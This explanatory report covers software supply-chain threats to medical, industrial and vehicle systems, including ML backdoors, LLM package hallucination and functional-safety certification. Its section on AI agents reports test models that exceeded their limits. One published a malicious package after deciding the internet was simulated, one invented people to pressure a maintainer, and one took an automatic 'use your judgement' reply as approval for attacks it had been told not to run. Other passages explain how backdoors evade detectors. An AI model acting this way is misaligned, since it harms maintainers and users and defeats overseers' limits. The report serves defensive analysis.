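A digital signature is a string of numbers that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The signature backdoor treats part of the input as a possible signature and changes the model's answer if the signature is valid. A defender without the key can't feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The XZ backdoor similarly responded only to input signed with a secret key. The guarantee doesn't cover a defender who can inspect the model's internals, because they might notice the part that checks signatures.

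That defender would also miss the random-number backdoor. Training usually starts from random numbers, and the attacker replaces them with numbers that look random but conceal a pattern. The attacker otherwise follows the agreed procedure and uses the agreed data. To distinguish the resulting model from one without the backdoor, the defender would have to solve a mathematical problem that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

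"Undetectable" here means that no computation of practical length can find the backdoor, if those beliefs are right. The stronger result covers two simple types of model, not modern image-recognition networks or large language models. Goldwasser and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. The result rules out a detector that works on every model, but a detector could still catch most backdoors that attackers plant.

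Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that backdoors planted only through the labels of poisoned data can't be this well hidden. Suppose an attacker uses a secret rule for what counts as a trigger to label 1,000 examples, then trains a model on them. If the model responds correctly to new triggers, it has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with 1,000 labelled examples of the same kind could run the same training and learn the rule too, so the attacker can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

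Both results can be true, because Goldwasser and colleagues' attacker doesn't rely on labels. Kaneko's proof excludes attackers who edit weights directly or tamper with the random numbers. The proof also assumes that the defender already has some inputs that set off the backdoor, which a company testing a new model does not have. The result is more useful after an incident, when investigators have collected some of these inputs and want to find others that set off the same backdoor.

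### Detection, retraining and filtering

Practical detectors look for side effects of a backdoor. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in their traffic-sign models that activated only when the sticker was present. Activation clustering looks for this kind of trace by comparing the model's internal activity across all training images with the same label. Poisoned images may form a separate group. Neural Cleanse searches for a small patch that would make the model give almost any image the same label.

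Backdoor detectors can work on the backdoors they were designed for. Neural Cleanse and three other detectors gave higher warning scores to a conventional backdoored model that Chen and colleagues used for comparison. All four failed to flag the team's own backdoored models because the detectors were run before compilation, when the trigger had no effect. Some detectors can't run on the compiled version, which often lacks the functions they need.

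Activation clustering needs the training data, so a company that downloads only the weights can't use it. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) combines two established methods for medical images, and describes detection software that healthcare security teams can install as scarce.

Retraining doesn't require finding the backdoor first, but its results vary. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. In three of the compiler experiments, fine-tuning cut the trigger's success rate from about 100% to 24%, 18% and 5%, still well above the clean models' rates of 10%, 10% and 1%. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that their signature backdoor can survive this kind of retraining.

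Khan and colleagues propose repairing a backdoored prompt with a small set of trusted, labelled images. Their method trains a new prompt to do the task well while moving it away from the suspect one. This weakened the backdoor more consistently than blurring or compressing the images, and mostly preserved accuracy. A hospital with trusted images could instead discard the suspect prompt and train another from scratch. Neither approach would help if the backdoor were in the main model's weights, because both replace only the prompt.

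Poisoned training data is easiest to filter out when it looks wrong. A person would notice a stop sign labelled as a speed limit, and the gibberish that Souly and colleagues used would be fairly easy to spot. Fluent articles containing false medical claims are much harder to remove. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review for health systems, describes having experts screen everything a language model learns from as impractical and too expensive. Souly and colleagues also cite an attack that teaches a model a secret response without including that response anywhere in the training data.

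Alber and colleagues instead checked the finished model's answers against a database of established medical relationships. According to the figures in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, this caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. The method works because medical claims can be looked up. It can't check a model's outline of a new patient's spinal cord, because no database contains the correct outline.

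The contouring company could filter its data more easily than the developer of a language model, because clinicians could check every outline in a few thousand scans. The company could also choose its own random numbers and train the model on its own computers. But it would then have to give up the downloaded model, which it chose because collecting and outlining thousands of scans was too expensive.

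## Do AI coding agents and AI attackers change the risk?

The contouring company's engineers may not choose all their packages themselves. Many developers now ask a language model for code, or leave the work to an AI coding agent, a system that writes code, runs commands and installs packages with limited human review. Both practices give attackers new openings. AI systems have also carried out supply-chain attacks, so far mainly during tests that went further than the testers intended. The abilities that make these attacks possible also help defenders find flaws in open-source code, but someone still has to fix those flaws.

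### Packages that don't exist

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, which researchers call package hallucination. An attacker who learns the invented name can register it, and the next developer who follows the same advice will install the attacker's code. This works even when the developer types the name correctly and the registry delivers the requested package.

Python makes such mistakes easy because a package's name in code can differ from its name in the registry. Programs import the imaging library Pillow as PIL, so a model may guess that the package is also called PIL. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) lists "pil" among the low-quality lookalikes already on PyPI.

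At the 2025 USENIX Security conference, Spracklen and colleagues published the best-known measurements of how often language models recommend software packages that do not exist. They gave about 40,000 programming questions to 16 models from 2023 and 2024 and collected 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. About half the questions came from Stack Overflow, a programming help site, and a language model wrote the rest. According to *PackMonitor* (2026), 19.7% of the recommended packages did not exist. The average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, and together the models generated 205,474 different names of nonexistent packages.

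*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) put the same questions to five newer models, released between October 2025 and March 2026, and checked the package names against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models mentioned did not exist. The one open model, from DeepSeek, did about as well as the others. The earlier gap between open and commercial models had therefore closed among leading models, but the commercial models had barely improved. All five made more mistakes in Python, the main language of machine learning, than in JavaScript.

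Churilov's study is a single-author preprint that leaves out the most capable models of late 2026. The models it tested also had no search tools, whereas an agent can look up a package before installing it.

Whether a model invents a package may depend more on the wording of the request than on the choice of model. In Raj and Sahu's tests, models that run on a developer's own computer invented packages in 0 to 10% of routine tasks but in 40 to 73% of tasks designed to make them do so. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) describes a request for help with a made-up npm package that 16 of 17 models treated as real. One of them supplied an installation command, a usage example and a security tip. A developer who half remembers a package's name could easily make a similar request.

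There is less evidence that attackers are exploiting this. Churilov found 2,282 names that did not exist when a model produced them. About six months later, someone had registered 25 of them, and at least one of those packages contained malware. If 4% of the packages a model mentions are invented, and each invented name is equally likely to come up, the chance that a mention leads to that malware is

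0.04 × 1/2,282 ≈ 0.000018,

or about 1.8 in 100,000. The real risk could be higher, because Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 of the packages and an attacker would choose names that come up often. All five models invented 104 of the same names, so a single registration could catch users of several companies' products, although the registries block some of these names.

An agent can check whether a package exists before installing it, but this doesn't help once an attacker has registered the name. Half the suspect names that Raj and Sahu's detector flagged were already on PyPI. The contouring company could instead restrict its agents to a list of packages that its engineers have approved. An invented name wouldn't be on that list, even if an attacker had registered it.

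### An agent with a developer's credentials

A package's installation script runs with the permissions of whoever started the installation. If a coding agent works in a developer's account, a package it installs can usually read the developer's source code, SSH keys and publishing tokens. The same is true when the developer installs the package, but an agent trying to fix a failing test may install several packages in a few minutes, and the developer may look only at the finished code.

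Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a malicious package that was available on PyPI for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs Python packages to check them for malware. The package stole credentials from the scanner, and the attacker used them to get further into the company's systems. The scanner was not a coding agent, but the incident shows the danger of letting a program install unknown code where that code can access credentials.

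Malicious code can also use an AI agent already on the victim's computer. In August 2025, attackers published altered versions of Nx, a tool for building JavaScript projects. The altered versions used victims' AI coding tools to search for passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. In the October 2026 attack on LiteLLM, the intruder found an owner's GitHub token in an experimental system that ran coding agents.

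Attackers can also mislead agents through "prompt injection", which means hiding instructions in text the agent will process, such as a package's documentation. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model resists prompt injection significantly better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Better resistance makes a successful attack less likely, but it doesn't reduce what the attacker can reach if one succeeds.

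The contouring company could limit the damage by running each agent in an isolated environment that contains only the code for its current task. An agent that repairs a test, for example, would run without the key that signs updates for hospitals, because it doesn't need that key.

### Attacks by AI agents

Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's models, published the malicious package on PyPI while Anthropic was testing its hacking ability. The instructions said the exercise had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. At one point the model recognised in its written reasoning that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real, but it then concluded that the internet was simulated. PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically.

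Anthropic initially reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model broke into real systems, including the run that produced the package. The company had switched off the safeguards it normally applies to released models, and says they would have blocked this behaviour.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, in July 2026. OpenAI says the main cause was an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards during security tests. The agents exploited flaws in shared infrastructure to reach the internet. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), they entered through a malicious dataset that could run code in Hugging Face's data-processing system, then moved through its internal network. Breaking into a model hub could give an attacker a way to change the models people download from it, although a break-in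 doesn't by itself change them.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed earlier signs of agents exploiting flaws and breaking out of their test environments.

The same month, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that assesses AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that the agent, again running Mythos 5, invented several people and used them to press a real maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer refused. In 10 of its 122 test runs, AISI found a total of 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the developers' filters against hacking. Its instructions had also made some tasks appear impossible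 to solve within the rules.

The agent's false identities resemble those used to pressure Lasse Collin before the XZ backdoor. But Jia Tan spent more than two years earning Collin's trust, while all the unsanctioned activity in AISI's test took place over about four days. An agent might make a campaign like Jia Tan's much cheaper, but AISI's incident doesn't show that an agent could contribute useful work for years without arousing suspicion.

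AISI later built a simulation to measure this kind of behaviour. It gave models difficult hacking challenges and recorded whether they attacked simulated open-source projects outside the permitted targets. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the results with OpenAI's filters switched off:

| Model | Runs with a complete supply-chain attack |
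|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission. An automatic reply told it to use its judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. It still carried out some complete attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to rule them out. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) cautions that Astra may have behaved this way partly because it recognised the simulation, but AISI still considers the behaviour concerning.

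OpenAI's own tests appear to give the opposite result. OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take harmful, unauthorised actions during web browsing and professional computer work. The findings may both be correct, because ordinary office work gives a model little reason to attack a software project. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that one of the simulations behind OpenAI's finding recorded 34 serious warnings for Astra in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. But Astra received more warnings than Sol for searching for credentials, the behaviour that would most worry a company letting an agent work near its release system.

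An AI attacker might also break into a company's network and go straight to the build server. In December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a simulated, well-defended network in every run it completed, at a median cost of $168. But the test included no human defenders or software release process, and a configuration mistake gave the model easier access than AISI intended.

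### Finding flaws and fixing them

AI systems can also find accidental vulnerabilities in open-source code before criminals do. In August 2025 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of a competition for systems that do this without human help. The competing systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted, and they repaired 43 of these. They also found 18 real flaws.

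In early 2026, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for vulnerabilities in Firefox, the open-source web browser. Over two weeks, the model found 22 that Firefox's developer, Mozilla, confirmed. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity and fixed most of the 22 in its next major release. Mozilla's confirmation makes this stronger evidence than a count of a model's own reports. But most open-source projects, unlike Mozilla, don't have paid security engineers who can assess a sudden batch of reports.

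In April 2026, Anthropic announced a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, more than 99% of which were still unpatched. The low repair rate shows how quickly a model can produce more work than maintainers can handle. It doesn't mean that maintainers had ignored the reports, since many of them were new.

Bad vulnerability reports also take up maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a file-transfer tool and library that many carmakers include in their vehicles. He ended curl's payments for vulnerability reports in January 2026, after a large number of poor submissions, many of them written with AI. Fewer than 1 in 20 of the reports curl received in 2025 described a real vulnerability. If a volunteer needs an hour to dismiss a false report, volunteers spend at least 19 hours on false reports for every real vulnerability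 reported.

Stenberg has also praised AI tools when a knowledgeable person uses them. In autumn 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a list of possible bugs he had found with such tools, and the project made about 50 fixes as a result. A reporter who checks the findings and proposes tested repairs can save maintainers work, but they still have to review the repairs. After AISI's incident, maintainers also have reason to wonder whether a helpful stranger is a person.

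Searching for vulnerabilities is also a limited defence against planted code. A model that read only XZ's public repository would have missed the altered build script in the release archive.

### From open-source code to a medical device

None of the AI attacks described here is known to have altered the software of a car, an aircraft or a medical device. The agents were trying to solve hacking challenges, and none is known to have tried to make a machine behave dangerously. The package-hallucination studies are also weak evidence about braking or flight-control software, because they tested Python and JavaScript. Developers usually write braking and flight-control software in C or C++, which have no central registry like PyPI or npm.

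The contouring company is more exposed because it writes its program in Python. If it used coding agents, an invented package could reach its development computers. The danger to patients would depend on what the agent's account could change and whether anyone compared the finished software with what the engineers meant to build.

AI-assisted repairs could also create a problem for the company's older workstations. When an open-source project publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new code to work out what was wrong. A web browser can usually update itself within days, but the company would need much longer to test the new library and install it at every hospital. Until then, the workstations would contain a publicly known flaw.

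## Has a compromised package ever reached equipment that can hurt people?

At least one published malicious package interferes with industrial machinery, but there is no public evidence that it ever ran in a plant. A compromised software update has disrupted hospitals, though the software was proprietary. One cyberattack contributed to a patient's death and another endangered stocks of blood plasma, but neither has a known link to an open-source package.

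| Case | Malicious package or update | What it reached | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp7Extend (disclosed 2025) | open-source package | no known user | none known |
| NotPetya (2017) | update to a proprietary program | computers at two American hospitals, among many others | about a week without important clinical systems |
| French blood service (2026) | none known | cold rooms for plasma | none; staff saved the plasma |
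| Synnovis (2024) | none known | laboratories that test blood | contributed to one death |

### Sharp7Extend

Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small computers that read sensors and operate valves and motors, control much industrial machinery. Operators often supervise a PLC through a program on an ordinary PC, which exchanges data with the PLC. Sharp7 is an open-source library for writing such programs for Siemens's S7 controllers. *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025) reported that a package called Sharp7Extend posed as an extension of Sharp7 on NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET software.

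Sharp7Extend included a complete, unaltered copy of Sharp7, so a developer who tried it would have found that it could communicate with a controller. It also had two pieces of malicious code. One crashed the program on the PC:

1. When the program began an exchange with the PLC, the code checked the date and continued only if it was before 6 June 2028.
2. It picked a random whole number from 1 to 99.
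3. If the number was above 80, it shut the program down immediately, without an error message.

Pandya gives the chance of a crash as 20% per exchange. (Nineteen of the 99 numbers are above 80, so the exact figure is 19.2%.)

The other piece of code interfered with writes, the messages that change a value in the PLC:

1. When the program started, the code looked for a trigger date in the program's settings. The package didn't supply one, so the code chose a random delay of 30 to 90 minutes instead.
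2. Until the delay ended, writes worked normally.
3. After that, about 80% of writes failed. The program received a zero each time, which in Sharp7 means success.

The crash code would often have ended the program before the delay was over, although Pandya describes both pieces of code operating together after it. At ten exchanges a minute, the program would crash after about 30 seconds on average. Its chance of surviving the 300 exchanges needed to reach half an hour is less than one in a billion billion billion, and every restart begins a new delay. The lost writes therefore matter mainly in a program that rarely runs the crash code, such as one that connects once in the morning and keeps the connection open all day.

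### What a lost write could do

Suppose the program on the PC fills a chemical tank and tells the PLC to close the inlet valve when the tank is 90% full. If the package drops that write, the valve stays open, but the program records it as closed. A program that sends the command once has an 80% chance of failing in this way. A program that repeats it every second until a sensor shows the valve closed would usually succeed within ten seconds, because the chance of losing ten writes in a row is about 11% (0.8^10). In either case, a switch that works independently of the PC and shuts the inlet when the liquid gets too high would prevent an overflow.

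An interlock is also safer because it can work without the PC. For example, opening a gate beside a conveyor can cut the motor's power through a switch wired to a safety controller. Siemens investigated the packages and confirmed that they could drop connections and make writes fail silently, but said they did not affect the integrity of the PLC's own software.

The danger is greater in a plant that runs part of an interlock through the PC. A mechanic might click "lock" on the screen before reaching into the conveyor. If the package loses that write to the PLC, the screen could show the conveyor as locked while the PLC can still start it. Pandya lists safety systems failing to engage as a possible consequence, but this would depend on the plant's design.

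A crash on the PC is less likely to move any equipment. The PLC normally keeps running its own program with the last values it received, so operators lose their view of the process but the basic controls still work.

### Who installed it?

Pandya names no victim. He reports 9,488 downloads in total for nine malicious packages from the same NuGet account, eight of which targeted databases, but gives no separate figure for Sharp7Extend. As with LiteLLM, the number of downloads overstates the number of victims, though TechRadar's *Industrial computing systems at risk from "time bombs" in malicious NuGet packages* used the heading "Thousands of victims". Siemens said the packages could be relevant only to "yet unknown, non-Siemens software" that included them.

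The motive is also unknown. A pseudonymous analyst, mayahustle (2025), doubted that this was an effective supply-chain attack, or even a malicious one. Developers who already used Sharp7 had little reason to switch to an unpopular extension, and the code sent its author no data showing whether it had worked. The analyst thought security research was a possible explanation.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with how carefully the author hid the code. The packages carried different authors' names and a forged signature, and the same account offered three harmless packages that made it look legitimate. A researcher who wanted to show that such an attack was possible could have used a harmless message, as Birsan did in his dependency-confusion tests, instead of code that breaks a stranger's factory software. Still, the concealment shows only that the author wanted to avoid detection. The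 author may never have had a particular plant in mind.

Siemens' *On the Malicious NuGet Packages Containing Logic Bombs* (2025) dates the last update to Sharp7Extend to 14 August 2024, so the malicious package was probably available for well over a year. SC Media's *Time-delayed malware spread by nefarious NuGet packages* reports that all nine packages are now gone from NuGet. However, they remain in programs that developers have already built with them, and the code that loses writes has no end date.

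### Poisoned updates

The NotPetya supply-chain attack reached hospitals. In June 2017, attackers distributed destructive malware through updates to M.E.Doc, a proprietary accounting program widely used in Ukraine. The malware spread far beyond M.E.Doc's customers because it could move between computers on a network.

One of its victims was Heritage Valley, a health system in Pennsylvania with two hospitals and nearly 80 smaller sites. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), staff lost access to patients' histories and laboratory records. Computer systems for cardiology, nuclear medicine, radiology and surgery were unavailable for about a week, and administrative systems for almost a month.

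The department called this a threat to public health and safety but mentioned no injured patients in its announcement. A Heritage Valley spokeswoman told TribLive that the hospitals kept caring for patients by using procedures for computer downtime. The charges against the six men are unproven, but the disruption is well documented.

NotPetya is strong evidence that a poisoned software update can interrupt care at hospitals that never chose that software. It is weaker evidence about medical devices, because the reported losses were in records and clinical computer systems. Nobody has reported that the attack changed a dose or a treatment.

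*Breaking trust*, a study by the American think tank the Atlantic Council, describes Dragonfly 2.0, a campaign against energy companies that ran from 2015 to 2017. The attackers used malicious copies of software updates, along with deceptive emails and infected websites, to enter the networks of more than 20 companies in the United States and Europe. At several companies they gained enough control to sabotage the power supply, although the study doesn't report that they did so.

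The study also lists Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant by tampering with their Siemens controllers, while hiding the changes from operators. It relied on methods such as stolen signing certificates and infected USB sticks, not on a poisoned open-source package.

### One component in many machines

Sharp7Extend had no known users, but a widely used component can end up in many machines. Treck, an American company, sells software that manufacturers build into devices to let them communicate over a network. In 2020 security researchers disclosed 19 vulnerabilities in this software, collectively called Ripple20. The Atlantic Council reports that they affected products from nearly a dozen manufacturers, potentially including hundreds of millions of devices. The manufacturers included Intel, which makes computer chips, and Caterpillar, which makes heavy machinery.

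The Ripple20 flaws show where planted code could travel, although they were mistakes, not a supply-chain attack, and Treck's software is proprietary. A manufacturer may buy a communications module that already contains another company's software, then put the module into a machine without ever dealing with that company. If an attacker had altered Treck's code before release, the altered code could have reached machines the same way.

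Newly planted code would probably have spread more slowly than the reach of the 19 flaws suggests. Those flaws were in code that manufacturers had been building into products for years. Planted code would reach only products that used the altered version, and some manufacturers would not adopt that version until their next model.

### A death in London and plasma in France

Synnovis runs laboratories for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. On 3 June 2024, a ransomware attack made its computers unusable and disrupted more than 10,000 appointments. The BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* reports that a patient at King's College Hospital died unexpectedly during the attack. The hospital trust investigated and found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result.

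The trust's finding shows that losing a laboratory's computers can contribute to a death even if every medical device works correctly, though it does not mean that the attack alone killed the patient. Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) calls this the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had caused or contributed to a death.

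On 2 November 2026, attackers raised the temperature and defrosting thresholds at three cold-storage sites of the French Blood Establishment (EFS), after breaking into a company that supplied the sites' refrigeration equipment. The EFS is France's only civilian blood service and supplies about 1,900 healthcare facilities, according to Help Net Security's *Cyberattack hits French blood banks* (2026). Alarms alerted the staff, who moved or secured the plasma. According to AP's *Cyberattack hits French blood bank site but no blood products were compromised*, the EFS lost no blood products and identified no effects on anyone's health.

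It is unclear how warm the cold rooms became. IBTimes UK's *Hackers Target French Blood Storage Systems, Reportedly Setting Temperatures to 110°C* attributes the 110°C figure to the French weekly *Le Canard enchaîné*. The EFS said only that the settings were extremely high. Even if a room normally kept at about −30°C was set to 110°C, it may not have reached that temperature.

The attack came during a wave of tampering with supermarket refrigerators across Europe. In late October, the security company Lupovis had seen people trying factory-default passwords on controllers made by the Danish company Danfoss. NPR's *Health intel-sharing group warns industry in wake of cyberattack* (2026) reports that thousands of refrigeration controllers in France had been open to the internet with almost no protection. Two pro-Russian groups claimed responsibility for the European attacks, but experts doubted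 their claims. *It's not just supermarkets* (Lotz, 2026) reports that France blamed an Iranian military unit for attacks on shops in October but had not publicly said who was behind the later wave.

Neither Synnovis nor the French blood service is known to have been attacked through an open-source package. The French case did involve a supplier, but there is no evidence that the attackers altered a software component before the supplier installed it. Both cases are evidence that digital attacks can affect patients, but they provide little evidence of how often poisoned packages do.

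### Why the record is so thin

None of these accounts traces an injury to a compromised open-source package. Several explanations are plausible, and they have different implications for the future.

Money probably explains much of this. An Atlantic Council study of 115 supply-chain attacks and serious vulnerabilities from the previous decade found that the people who compromised open-source code were usually criminals, and that their code usually stole data. Help Net Security's *Open-source malware zeroes in on developer environments* (2026) reports that the software company Sonatype found more than 450,000 new malicious components in 2025, many aimed at computers that hold passwords and access keys. Criminals can use or sell stolen keys, but they make no money from disabling equipment unless someone pays to have it restored.

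Governments may have other motives. They were behind almost a quarter of the Atlantic Council's cases, and hijacked updates more often than other attackers did. The study collected only public incidents and did not sample them at random, so it can't show how often governments have tried this in secret.

Attackers who want to disrupt machinery may find it easier to connect to it directly than to poison a package. In *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, five US government agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) describe attackers who search the internet for poorly protected controllers and connect to them. The agencies say the attackers use AI to write their scripts and also use snap7, a legitimate open-source library for communicating with Siemens PLCs. An attacker with this kind of access can choose the target and the timing, whereas someone who publishes a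 poisoned package has to wait for a stranger to install it and may never learn whether that stranger runs any dangerous equipment.

The same warning gives reason to doubt that operators keep safety systems off the internet and out of attackers' reach. The controllers under threat include Siemens's F-series, which is designed for safety functions. The agencies think the attackers are mostly gathering information and preparing for later attacks, and they don't report that anyone has disabled a safety function. But they warn that some owners may not realise their controllers are exposed, because outside contractors have remote access.

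Isolation also works better against theft, which needs a connection, than against sabotage. Sharp7Extend needed only a clock and a random number, so it would have worked just as well in an isolated plant if an engineer had built it into a program and carried that program in.

Slow updates offer some protection against attacks that people discover quickly. In March 2026, attackers released two malicious versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript package for web requests. IT-Online's *Supply chains under attack* (2026) reports that both were gone within hours. If a manufacturer fetches the newest version of a package at four random times a year, and a malicious version is available for three hours, the chance that the manufacturer receives it is about 12 hours out of 8,760, or 1 in 730.

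Many developers' computers fetch new package versions far more often than finished products do. Help Net Security's *Open-source attacks move through normal development workflows* (2026) describes how automatic update tools brought malicious releases into unrelated projects during 2025. Updating a finished product slowly doesn't protect its developers' computers. It also does little against malicious code that stays hidden for a year, and once such code is in a product, slow updates keep it there longer.

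A compromised package may still have hurt someone without anyone recognising it. The EFS caught the tampering because its cold rooms had alarms and everyone knew roughly how cold they should be. Freund found the XZ backdoor because he knew how long a login should take. But an operator whose program crashes twice a week may blame a loose cable, and a clinician who corrects a misplaced spinal cord outline would probably blame the model.

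The effects of an attack can take a long time to establish, even when the attack is publicly known. King's College Hospital's trust publicly confirmed the link between the Synnovis attack and the patient's death about a year later. *Scale of Synnovis breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward* (Scroxton, 2026) reports that another NHS trust confirmed the theft of its patients' data only in June 2026. In those cases, investigators already knew which attack to investigate. After an unexplained machine failure, they would first need a reason to suspect the software, and then a record of which packages it contained.

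This doesn't make hidden injuries likely. Attackers' motives and the easier routes available to them explain most of the record without hidden injuries, and widespread sabotage would be hard to mistake for bad luck. But some code that could cause harm has not yet activated. The eight database packages published alongside Sharp7Extend contain code to start crashing programs in August 2027 or November 2028. Pandya notes that by then, the developers who installed them may have moved to other companies.

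## Would safety certification notice a malicious component or tool?

A company that sells cars, aircraft, medical devices or industrial controls usually has to show that it followed a functional-safety standard during development, and an outside assessor often reviews the evidence. This process could expose some planted code, especially in aircraft software at the strictest level, where engineers have to account for every line. At lower levels it would probably miss most planted code, because it relies on methods for finding honest mistakes.

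A functionally safe product can still have faults. *Knowledge and skills requirements for the software design and testing* (2019) explains that such a product stays safe, or at least limits the harm, when a fault occurs.

### Hazards and integrity levels

ISO 26262 adapts the approach of the general standard, IEC 61508, to road vehicles. Medical and aircraft software have their own standards, IEC 62304 and DO-178C respectively.

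Under IEC 61508, engineers list the hazards, estimate how often each could occur and how much harm it could do, and add safety functions until the remaining risk is tolerable. Suppose a chemical tank's ordinary controls would let it overflow about once in 10 years, and its owner considers one overflow in 5,000 years tolerable. A separate shut-off can then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which puts it at safety integrity level (SIL) 2.

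| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, if the function works continuously |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's third edition, keeps the rule that no single system may be given a target better than the SIL 4 limits.

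The other standards assign levels differently. ISO 26262 bases the level on how badly a failure could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and how easily the driver could prevent it. DO-178C runs from Level E, for software that can't affect safety, to Level A, for software whose failure could cause a crash. In IEC 62304, Class C covers software that could contribute to death or serious injury.

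### Where an attacker fits

IEC 61508 distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic failures. A random hardware failure happens when a part wears out or breaks. Engineers can't predict when a particular part will fail, but they can estimate how many out of a thousand will fail each year. A systematic failure has a definite cause, such as a programming mistake, and will recur under the same conditions until somebody changes the design.

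Planted code counts as a systematic fault under the standard's definitions. Ladkin (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, quotes a note under which every failure of a safety system is systematic unless it is a random hardware failure. BSI's *Integrating Functional Safety and Cybersecurity* (2025), a guide from Britain's national standards body, also treats deliberate action as one possible cause of systematic failures.

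The difficulty lies in how companies deal with systematic faults. IEC accepts that nobody can generally calculate how likely these faults are. A company instead follows prescribed methods, such as reviews and tests, and may then claim that it has met the numerical target for its level. Decades of practice support the view that these methods reduce mistakes, but provide little evidence about whether they catch code written to get past them. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) similarly distinguishes the failures that safety engineers study from an "intentional, goal-directed and adaptive adversary".

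Thomas (2015), in *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, wrote that a safety case changes profoundly if the chance of a catastrophe depends mainly on how much somebody wants to cause it. Bishop (2015), in *EC 61508 and cybersecurity*, accepted that engineers can model the consequences of attacks and accidents in the same way, but added that the likelihood of random events is fairly constant, while the likelihood of deliberate ones varies and is hard to quantify.

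The tank's owner calculated 5,000 years by multiplying 10 years by 500. This assumes that the shut-off is no more likely to fail during an overflow than at any other time. An attacker who has altered both the control program and the shut-off can make them fail together, causing an overflow whenever the attacker chooses.

*Cyber-security meets functional safety*, by the consultancy Risktec, is more optimistic. It argues that measures against systematic failures often resemble security measures, so a company can take credit for them in a cybersecurity assessment. This is reasonable for some measures but not others. An independent reviewer might question a strange piece of code even if its author expected a review, but a fixed set of tests is much less useful against an attacker who has read it.

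### What IEC 61508 requires about attacks

The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, required engineers to consider foreseeable malevolent actions when they identify hazards. If they find a security threat, they should analyse it and the system's vulnerabilities. *Inadequate Risk Analysis Might Jeopardize The Functional Safety of Modern Systems* (2018) therefore overstates the problem for IEC 61508 when it claims that functional-safety standards do not consider security threats that could lead to accidents.

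*Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* finds that none of these clauses requires a specific protective action. It compares them with security problems that investigators reported at nuclear power plants, including software updates that contained malware. In the author's view, neither IEC 61508 nor IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants such as refineries, would eliminate any of those problems.

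The third edition of IEC 61508 will change little in this respect. Voting on its first part closed on 13 November (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. IEC's summary of the final text limits the requirements on malevolent action to hazard and risk analysis, and refers readers to the IEC 62443 security standards for the rest. The summary omits a sentence from the 2025 draft that called it "essential" to protect every relevant stage of development against foreseeable cyber risks.

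Some engineers think it makes sense to handle safety and security separately. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) calls security "largely orthogonal" to functional safety and concludes that engineers can tackle it independently. Separate specialists can do the two jobs, but each has to know what the other has not checked. BSI warns against assuming that a safety sign-off always includes an adequate security sign-off, or that a product arrives with its integrity intact.

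### Software of unknown provenance

*An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (2024) describes open-source components as once anathema in safety-critical systems but now normal. Safety standards accept such components in several ways.

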